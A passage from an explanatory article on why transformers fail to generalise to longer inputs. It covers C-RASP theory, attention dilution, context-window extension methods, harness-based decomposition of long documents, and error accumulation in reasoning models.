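| 1 | #a − #b ≥ 0 | No bracket closes before it opens |
| 2 | #a − #b ≤ 4 | At most four brackets are open |
| 3 | Lines 1 and 2 are true | The nesting depth is allowed at this position |
| 4 | Line 3 is true at every position so far | The depth has been allowed throughout |
| 5 | #a = #b | Every open bracket has closed |
| 6 | Lines 4 and 5 are true | The string is correct |

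The string abba has two of each letter, so it passes line 5. But at the third letter #a − #b is −1, so line 1 is false there and line 4 stays false from then on. The string aaaaabbbbb fails line 2 at its fifth letter. Line 4 is itself a count, since it holds when line 3 has been false at zero positions. The program therefore has one count inside another, which corresponds to two transformer layers. Without line 2, the program would accept matched brackets of any depth.

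### Why parity has no program

Parity has no C-RASP program because counts and comparisons cannot produce an answer that keeps alternating. Consider strings made only of a's. The program starts from lines such as "this letter is an a", which are true throughout. The count of positions where a line is true grows by one at each step if the line stays true, and stops growing if the line stays false. Any sum of such counts eventually stays constant or changes at a steady rate, so a comparison between two sums eventually settles on true or false. Later lines can only count positions where these settled lines are true, so they settle too. The correct answer for parity, however, changes with each new a.

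Position information helps only partly. Huang and colleagues also studied an extended C-RASP in which program lines can use repeating position patterns, such as "this position is even", and can refer to nearby positions. A program in this extended language can check whether a string of only a's has even length. But once b's can appear anywhere, a position no longer determines how many a's came before it, and Huang and colleagues proved that no program in the extended language can compute parity.

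Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers also have no program, but for a different reason. Suppose Alice knows the first half of a string of 2N symbols and Bob knows the second half. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any task with a program, Bob can do all the computation in his half if Alice sends him only about log N bits, enough for a few counts. Checking whether the two halves are identical would require a message about as long as Alice's half. Parity would require only one bit, so this argument does not rule out a program for parity.

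The result for addition is consistent with the successes with place-value labels. The theory covers transformers with ordinary absolute position encodings or none, and the labels supply the information these transformers lack about which digits match.

### An idealised learner

To connect programs with training, Huang and colleagues analysed an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that can read n symbols, is correct on every string of up to n/2 symbols, and has almost the lowest complexity penalty among such transformers. The penalty rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on distant positions.

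If the task has a program in the extended C-RASP, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, which is twice the training length. The existence of a program puts a bound on the penalty that does not rise with n, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty within this bound. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, and the learner discards it once the training strings are long enough to include that string, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

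Real training adjusts weights step by step on a sample of strings and is not guaranteed to find the least complex solution, so whether the theory predicts its results is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues tested this with small transformers on 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled in 2020. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have programs in the extended C-RASP and failed on the other four, which provably have none. One of those four contains the strings in which the last letter other than e is b. A recurrent network needs to remember only one letter to recognise this language, and LSTMs did well on the whole set.

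Eight algorithmic tasks showed the same pattern. Transformers copied longer strings when no symbol occurred twice, because they could find the current symbol in the original and write the one after it. They had trouble when symbols repeated. Huang and colleagues chose training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results show what well-tuned runs can do. The theory still explains which tasks resisted tuning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for this type of transformer and uses a variant whose idealised learner can also handle a growing vocabulary.

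### Length complexity

Huang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists but did not determine how long it is. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call the shortest sufficient length the length complexity. For the set of rules that can be written in at most c symbols, it is the smallest N such that any two rules that ever give different answers do so on some string of at most N symbols. A learner that knows the right answer for every string up to length N can eliminate every rule in the set but the correct one.

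How much data a task requires depends on which other rules the learner might choose. Chen and colleagues found a length complexity of 2n − 2 for machines with n states and no other memory, so strings of up to two letters are enough for two states. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the correct rule accepts the empty string, a, aa and bb, and rejects b, ab and ba. The only two-state machine that fits accepts strings with an even number of b's. These seven strings are therefore enough to identify parity if the learner considers only two-state machines, while a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 letters still gets longer ones wrong.

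For transformers, Izzo and colleagues derived sufficient lengths by showing that a short string can stand in for a long one. Suppose two one-layer transformers agree on all short strings. If attention averages over the input, each transformer gives roughly the same output for a string with 6,000 a's and 4,000 b's as for one with 6 a's and 4 b's, so the two must also roughly agree on the long string. This substitution fails for parity, because strings with 6,000 and 6,001 a's have almost identical proportions but opposite answers.

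Their bound for one layer is on the order of the larger of 2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε². The first term comes from rounding, where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. In the second term, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position pattern, S is the number of different symbols, τ is how far back attention can single out nearby positions, and ε is the allowed error. When the second term dominates, halving the allowed error quadruples the sufficient length. For two layers, the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

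These are upper limits, and shorter training strings may be enough. In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues found that the error levelled off as test strings got longer. The level was lower when training strings were longer, and higher for tasks that needed larger weights, longer periods or more symbols.

### No general formula for a safe length

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that is always long enough, even for programs with only two layers. Their proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

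For any equation of this kind, Yang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. To encode x · y = z, for example, the string starts with n x's, followed by m blocks, each containing n z's and one y, together with some markers. The string then has n × m z's. Other lines of the program check that all parts of the string use the same values for the unknowns.

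If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, as does a trivial program that always answers "no". Only a string that encodes a solution can distinguish the two programs. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length, a computer could try every string up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. No computer can do that for every equation, so no such algorithm exists. A sufficient length exists for each program size, because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but the length grows faster than any computable function.

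Chen and colleagues had found computable bounds for two-layer programs, but only for a restricted kind that excludes conditions such as #a − #b ≤ 4, which the bracket program needs. Izzo and colleagues assumed that small changes inside the network have limited effects, an assumption that also seems to exclude some C-RASP programs. Neither result conflicts with the impossibility proof.

The proof applies to transformers that keep enough precision inside attention to account for every position. If a transformer rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention too, very small attention weights become zero and it can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues showed that such fixed-precision transformers have a computable length complexity, which grows exponentially with their size. They used the rule "the string contains exactly n a's" to show that this bound is tight. Writing n =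 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits, but the rule accepts no string shorter than a million letters. The restriction to fixed precision also means that these transformers can't express majority.

The impossibility result means that engineers cannot rely on a universal formula for how long training strings must be. They have to test at the lengths they care about or restrict the kind of rule a model can learn. Some tasks do not need enormous strings, however. For one-layer programs, which include majority, Chen and colleagues found a bound on the required length that grows only with the square of the largest constant.

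Yang and colleagues suggest that the result may help explain why transformers that generalise from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, eventually fail. This explanation seems weak for simple tasks, because the proof relies on programs built to encode hard equations and doesn't show how long strings must be for any particular short program. Imperfect training, or attention that spreads too thinly over long inputs, could cause the same failures.

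### Why capped parity is still hard

A capped version of parity shows why a program's size matters as well as its existence. In this task, a string must contain an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 2k. A C-RASP program can solve it by listing every permitted count (#a = 0, or #a = 2, and so on up to 2k), so by the original theory, transformers should generalise to longer strings. In experiments, they failed even with a cap of around 50 a's.

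Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this apparent contradiction by the number of training strings required. Their result covers fixed-precision programs and programs without nested counts. They reduce the bound on the number of strings from doubly to singly exponential in program size by showing that any two different programs can be separated by a string that compresses well, for instance as "a repeated a million times". Far fewer strings have such short descriptions than there are strings of the same length.

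The program for capped parity grows in proportion to k, so the bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. The program for the rule "more than k a's" only has to store k in binary, so its bound is polynomial in k. Transformers generalised almost perfectly on this rule but failed on capped parity at moderate k. These results fit the theory, but the bound is only an upper limit, so capped parity may not need exponentially many examples.

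The same reasoning applies to ordinary parity. Real inputs have a maximum length, so a long enough list of even counts would always cover them. Asking how fast a program grows with input length is therefore more useful in practice than asking whether one exists.

### Longer training strings or more of them

With a fixed number of training tokens, a researcher can train on many short strings or fewer long ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) compares the two options for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

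The correct network and the trained one can each change state as they read random letters. A network of this kind cannot return to a state it has left, so the pair can pass through only a limited number of stages, at most C. Strings shorter than C may end before the pair reaches a stage where the two networks disagree. With an alphabet of s letters, each new letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the pair to the next stage, if there is one.

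Suppose training uses N random strings of up to K letters, and let q be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With high probability, the error rate at every length from K upwards is then at most

s/(s − 1) × B/(N × q),

where B depends mainly on the sizes of the two networks. If K is below C, q is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

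Longer strings greatly reduce the data needed around the threshold but hardly help well beyond it. For two symbols and C = 10, q is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee about 600-fold and the total tokens about 300-fold. Doubling the length again to 40 raises q almost to 1. This cuts the number of strings by less than half, so the total tokens rise slightly.

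Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary training on three families of tasks. In the first, the network had to detect whether every symbol of an alphabet had appeared. If the alphabet has 15 symbols, about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with about 78% of random strings of length 60. A training set of very short strings would therefore contain hardly any positive examples. In the second, the network counted alternating blocks of a's and b's, and in the third it listed the symbols that had followed the current one earlier in the string.

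Henry and colleagues tested each network on strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, to match the assumptions of the theorem. In all three families, longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed. More complex target rules required longer strings and more of them, whereas the size of the trained network made relatively little difference. The constants in the bound are too large for it to be used to choose a training length, but the result is a reason to include longer strings when short ones rarely contain the relevant event.

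### Keeping track of a state

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives. A chess program, for example, does this after every move. A recurrent network must do it by design, while a transformer can look back at the whole input at each step.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the amount of training data needed, even when test strings are no longer than the training strings. Their main task was to add a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by m, which is parity when m = 2. Across more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which a network learned the task with at least one of 15 combinations of learning rate and seed. The table shows the parity results for networks given only the final answer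 as a target and trained on an even mix of lengths. The dense state space model in the last column is a recurrent network in which each input symbol selects a matrix that multiplies the whole state.

| Longest strings | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 37 examples | 16 | 6 |
| 10 symbols | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| 20 symbols | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| 30 symbols | Not learned | 54 | 70 |

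Intermediate steps made parity easier to learn. When transformers wrote out the running totals after reading the input, they learned parity up to 20 symbols from 744 examples. Recurrent networks did best when they gave each total immediately after the symbol it depended on. In that format, an LSTM learned parity up to 30 symbols from two examples. It needed about 37,000 examples when it had to read the whole string before giving the totals, probably because its state could not hold enough of the input.

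Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with others. They added up the examples needed to train a separate model for each length and divided the total by the number needed to train one model on all lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means the lengths share a solution. For remainders modulo 5 with written totals, the transformers' ratio was 0.28, so the separate models needed only 28% as many examples in total as the joint one. In every format, the transformers' ratio was around 1 or lower. The LSTM and the dense state space model had ratios well above 1, except when they had to write the totals after reading the whole input.

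The networks with high ratios were also the ones that generalised to longer strings. This makes sense if they learn one update that they can repeat at any length, while transformers learn a separate solution for each length. The evidence is a correlation across a few small models and two kinds of task, the other of which was combining rearrangements of five objects.

A recurrent design does not guarantee this kind of sharing. Mamba, the state space model that added 1,000-digit numbers with the help of pointers, shared only slightly more than transformers, whether it gave running totals or only a final answer. Mamba updates each component of its state separately. Other researchers have restored length generalisation in state space models by letting each input symbol control how the components mix, as in the dense model.

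## Documents longer than those in training

For people who use language models, length generalisation mostly concerns documents. A lawyer might give a model a thousand pages of contracts and ask when one expires or how many lack a termination clause. Developers train large language models mostly on short texts, which take less compute to process, and then do some training on longer texts to extend the length the models can handle. "Longer than in training" can therefore mean longer than the texts in pretraining, in the extension, or in later fine-tuning on a particular task.

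### The advertised window and the usable length

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once, which for GPT-5.4 is a million. Accuracy can fall long before the window is full. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Longer inputs significantly reduced scores on tracking a changing state and on learning a pattern from observations in the text. Even the strongest models scored below the maximum on state tracking, and some models with similar scores on recall tests scored differently on these two tasks.

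*General Decision Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell at much shorter lengths. Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers, was right 93.5% of the time on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. The short and long texts came with different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. In a separate test, all three models did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text, so the usable length also depends on where the evidence is.

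Performance on long documents depends even more on what the question requires. The common needle-in-a-haystack test hides one fact in a long text and asks for it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard set of long-context tests that includes this one. They have not saturated OOLONG, where a model has to classify every item in a long document and combine the results. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder. Several frontier models did well on the easier tasks, but scores dropped sharply as difficulty rose.

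Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a theory of why tasks that need only a few facts extend more easily to longer texts. They treat text as k tokens that determine the answer, with random background tokens around them. They prove that if k stays fixed as the text grows, a simplified form of attention that learns from short sequences also predicts well on longer ones. The proof assumes that the model combines only nearby tokens. This is often untrue in practice, but position coupling can remove the requirement. In experiments on synthetic tasks, transformers generalised to greater lengths when k was smaller.

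Golowich and colleagues also found that transformers that handle ordinary text longer than their training documents predict the next token accurately from a small number of earlier tokens. A model may therefore continue a long document fluently but be unable to count the contracts in it.

### How attention spreads out

Attention gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the right token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times each of theirs. Among 20 tokens, its share is 148/(148 + 19), or about 89%. Among 2,000 tokens, the same lead gives it only 148/(148 + 1,999), or about 7%.

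| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 43% | 7.3 |
| 2,000 | 7% | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 15.9 |

This effect is called attention dilution or dispersion. It does no harm in a task such as majority, where the network needs an average over all the letters, but it matters when the answer depends on a particular token.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable in a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and a fixed vocabulary. The attention scores in such a network stay within a limited range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can get more than e^δ/n of the attention weight, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

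In two Gemma models given a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, the average spread δ across attention heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most about 7% of its weight. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, enough in principle for a head to put most of its weight on one token among a million. The theorem guarantees that dilution happens eventually, but the length at which it becomes harmful varies greatly from head to head.

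Dilution also changes the input to later layers. Attention computes an average, and the average of a large sample varies less than that of a small one. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, proved that if tokens are independent and their contributions average to zero, the variance of attention's output across different inputs vanishes as length grows. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, with random tokens and no positional encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the input length roughly halved it. It also fell with ordinary sentences, which don't meet the proof's assumptions. The later layers must then distinguish inputs that lie closer together than those in training.

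Layer normalisation, which rescales attention's output to a standard spread, is a possible remedy. Li and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to find the largest of up to 16 items. Normalising after attention raised average accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% on 1,024 items, and from 20.8% to 22.6% on 16,384 items. The improvement was consistent across 100 seeds, but it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

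Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, studied a case in which normalisation should help more. Their network reads a list of different tokens and must give equal probability to every token missing from the list. They considered a simple network that weights all tokens equally, meets a balance condition, and does this task with a score margin of C on lists of one and two tokens. They proved that it still ranks the tokens correctly on a list of s tokens, but the guaranteed margin shrinks to 2C/s. With C = 10 and 20 tokens, the guaranteed margin is 1, so a missing token might be only 2.7 times as probable as a listed one. The scores still contain the right information at a smaller scale, and rescaling can restore it. Normalising after attention helped on this task, on finding a maximum and on nested brackets. On two other formal languages, it made a clear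 difference in only one case.

### Searching a million tokens

In real documents, the wrong tokens may contribute misleading information. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues studied this at lengths of up to about a million tokens in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They built BlockSearch, a retrieval model with 0.6 billion weights. It reads a collection of documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and writes the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time.

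The table compares it with a conventional search system that was trained from the same base model and turns each document into a vector separately. The second column gives the size of the correct document's contribution to one layer's attention output, as a share of the total.

| Documents | Right document's share | BlockSearch accuracy | Conventional search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
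| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

Conventional search also became much less accurate, even though it computes each document's vector separately, so other documents cannot dilute it. A larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one, which makes the task harder. Dilution can therefore explain at most the gap between the two systems, which appears only after 1,000 documents. The accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, which had no training on the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range. Gollapudi and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse is general, but the drop is close to that of conventional search, so much of it could come from having more similar documents to choose between.

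In BlockSearch, the attention output shrank by only 36% as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. Material from wrong documents had replaced material from the right one, and normalisation would enlarge both equally. With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in the layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, more often than the model wrote the right code. With 10,000, this happened for only 8% of queries, so the network had usually failed to locate the right document.

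### Sharpening attention

The lead a token needs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so one remedy is to multiply all attention scores by a factor proportional to that logarithm. The logarithm is about 2.5 times as large at 2,000 tokens as at 20, so the lead of 5 among 20 tokens becomes 12.7 among 2,000, and the right token gets over 99% of the weight. With this change, BlockSearch's accuracy on 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%.

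Restricting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores raised accuracy to 18.8%. Adding a learned constant to the softmax total, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one, gave only 2.5%. Combining scaling with restriction gave about 20%, about the same as conventional search.

On LIMIT, a test that is hard for conventional search, the same combination found a correct document for 13.5% of queries among 10,000 biographies, compared with 2.9% for conventional search. The combination's accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

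Sharpening a model's attention after training is riskier. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) lowered the softmax temperature of an already trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same effect as multiplying the scores. Accuracy fell at every proportion of misleading passages, probably because the network's other weights were adapted to the original temperature. Veličković and colleagues also warn that if a wrong item has the highest score, sharper attention gives it even more weight. They propose adapting the temperature to each input. When Li and colleagues tried this on 16,384 items, accuracy at finding the maximum rose from 20.8% to 27.1%, or to 30.4% with layer normalisation.

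Researchers have not agreed on how much to sharpen attention. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that earlier theories recommended multipliers ranging from the square root of log n to the square of log n. They prove that the right growth rate depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that attention heads differ too much for one factor to suit them all.

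Other designs change which tokens take part in attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With entmax, models became better at finding a maximum in longer inputs, but if entmax is too selective, training gets no signal from the tokens it excludes. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) combines a recurrent network with attention that switches on only where the next token is hard to predict, at about 40% of positions during training. The combined model kept the recurrent network's robustness beyond the training length, while a transformer and other hybrid designs deteriorated.

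### Stretching rotary encodings

Even with sharp attention, a model must still handle positions that did not occur in training. Most methods for extending pretrained models adjust their rotary encodings, which divide an attention vector into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed as the position increases. Suppose a model trained on texts of 32,000 tokens has one pair that completes a turn every 100 tokens and another that needs 200,000. In training, the fast pair turned 320 times, so it passed through every angle. The slow pair reached only 58 degrees, so a text of 128,000 tokens would rotate it to angles that did not occur in training, up to 230 degrees.

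Dividing every position by four would bring the slow pair back to 58 degrees. But it would also squeeze neighbouring tokens together, and *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains that this makes it harder for the model to capture relations between adjacent words. *YaRN* (2023) therefore leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slow ones by the full factor and slows those in between by less. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the criterion for sorting the pairs as the number of full turns each makes within the training length. YaRN also rescales the attention scores by an amount that depends on the stretch. Fine-tuning models with this method took less than 0.1% as much data as pretraining.

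Even with stretched encodings, a short training text covers only the start of the new range of positions. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) cover the rest by training with randomised positions. This technique, also used for addition, comes from *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), but Mehta, Yin and Durrett widen the range of positions gradually during training.

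In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 examples from BABILong, whose questions require combining three facts hidden in a long passage. The training texts had at most 8,000 tokens.

| Training method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1% | 92.5% | 90.2% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 89.5% | 89.5% | 82.3% | 67.2% |
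| Randomized YaRN | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 83.9% |

The base model already supported 32,000 tokens, so the 16,000-token test is longer than the fine-tuning texts but still within the model's range. Applying YaRN at test time to a model without fine-tuning raised the average beyond 8,000 tokens only from 20.7% to 21.2%. In MRCR, a model must return particular passages from long conversations. Training on 60 examples of up to 8,000 tokens gave a score of 68.8 at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens with Randomized YaRN, compared with 44.1 with YaRN alone.

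The advantage was much smaller on LongBench v2, which uses naturally occurring documents. On documents longer than those in training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.2% with Randomized YaRN and 39.7% with YaRN alone. Guessing would score 25%. Making positions familiar therefore seems to solve only part of the problem with real documents.

Developers can avoid extrapolation by training on longer texts, but this can weaken other abilities. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that accuracy on questions that models answered from memory rose as the training window grew to an intermediate size, then fell. As a rough rule, gains stopped or reversed once the window was 10 to 100 times as long as the average test text.

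### A program that divides the text

A system can also avoid giving the network a long input. *You don't need long context* (2026) kept inputs short by frequently compacting the earlier text, and found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy across a broad range of long tasks. A token late in a long context may cost up to seven times as much to generate as an early one, so the saving can be large.

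*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) uses a Recursive Language Model (RLM), in which a program holds the document and the main model does not receive it directly. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh language model call and combines the answers. Each call looks like a familiar short task, even when the whole task is new. In the main experiments, the calls go only one level deep.

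Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B only on short versions of six tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They then tested it on longer versions.

| Task | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 64 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
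| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 |

On MRCRv2, the number of passages to find also rose from two to eight, so the test changed more than length.

The experiments compared the RLM with three alternatives. The plain model received the whole text, with YaRN extending its context window when the text did not fit. CodeAct could run code on the stored text but could not call further models. Pi, a coding agent, kept the text in a file and could hand work to other agents. The plain model often scored higher than the others on the short training texts, but less of its improvement carried over to long ones. The RLM's scores on long texts closely followed its training scores.

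Code alone was often enough on MRCRv2 and on GraphWalks, which involves following links in a graph. A program that finds the right passages or follows the links works at any length, and CodeAct generalised well. CodeAct did less well on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, because no simple program can judge what category a sentence belongs to. The RLM sent batches of short passages to the model for labelling and used code to combine the labels, so a text eight times as long needs about eight times as many calls, each of the usual size. On OOLONG, these calls had similarly high accuracy in training and testing. Pi had the same ability to delegate but learned habits that worked only on short texts, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists without using code.

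In these experiments, the combination of model and program generalises to longer texts. The network still processes short inputs, and a loop in the code handles the length, much as movable pointers did for Mamba on addition tasks. This is practical for tasks that divide into separate parts, but it does not show that a transformer can use a four-million-token input by itself.

The main model must also find a suitable way to divide each new task, and training on short tasks did not reliably teach this. On eight other long-context benchmarks, the same training raised the RLM's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the plain model's 22.6 before training. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.5 as a plain model and 46.1 in the RLM, and training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points.

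Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 58.5, by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on worked solutions to synthetic exercises. Claude Opus 5.5 designed these exercises after seeing separate examples from each benchmark. The content of the test tasks was new to the trained model, but the exercises had already taught it ways to divide up such tasks.

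## Long step-by-step procedures in reasoning models

Without a program to divide up the work, a language model has to carry out a long procedure by writing out the steps itself. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so in principle these models could follow a known method for as many steps as it takes. But their accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, even when the method is simple enough for a child. Researchers disagree about whether the models never learned the general procedure or know it but make mistakes while carrying it out.

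### From multiplication to the Tower of Hanoi

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and almost never got the right answer with longer numbers.

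Dziri and colleagues represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results. Models answered correctly more often when parts of the graph had appeared in their training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a computation to ones remembered from training, and that errors in early steps spread to later ones.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

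The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but accuracy fell to about zero at around ten disks, which take 1,023. It failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size, so finding the method was not the main difficulty.

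### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025) raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One is that a complete list of moves may not fit in the output, and Lawsen pointed to answers in which a model wrote that it would stop listing moves. This explains failures on very tall towers well. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, about five times the models' limit of 64,000. Ten disks need only about 10,000, so the limit does not explain the collapse there.

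Another objection is that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, yet the test counted them as failures. This objection doesn't apply to the failure with three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly. This shows that the models can write the algorithm as code, but not that they can carry out its steps themselves, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had tested.

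Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models give their solutions a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The models still had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but they solved river-crossing puzzles that have a solution with more than 100 pairs.

The steepness of the collapse is weak evidence about its cause. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, it solves 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. A plot of these success rates against the number of disks looks like a sudden breakdown, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

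### Errors that add up

Mistakes that are not independent could also cause such a decline. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up inside the network until one of them changes a token. They define an error vector at each output token as the difference between the model's internal vector and that of an ideal model that always answers correctly. The model writes a wrong token if this vector's length exceeds a threshold τ. Smaller errors disappear when the model chooses a token, so accuracy on short tasks can be almost perfect.

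The whole answer is correct if the largest error vector stays below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this vector has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task. The variance grows with c² because the errors are correlated. For example, slightly wrong attention weights can let in a little information from irrelevant tokens. These tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, so the errors they cause tend to be in the same direction. The sum of c identical errors has a variance proportional to c², whereas independent errors would partly cancel and give a variance proportional to c.

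These assumptions lead to the formula

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise. The function γ(s, x) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. Only r and q have to be fitted to the data.

For q = 2, Γ(1) = 1, and integrating e⁻ᵗ from 0 to 1/(rc²) gives an accuracy of 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.0001. The last column shows the accuracy if errors were independent, with a constant error rate per step chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

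| Task length c | 1/(rc²) | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 4 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 0.0625 | 6% | 16% |

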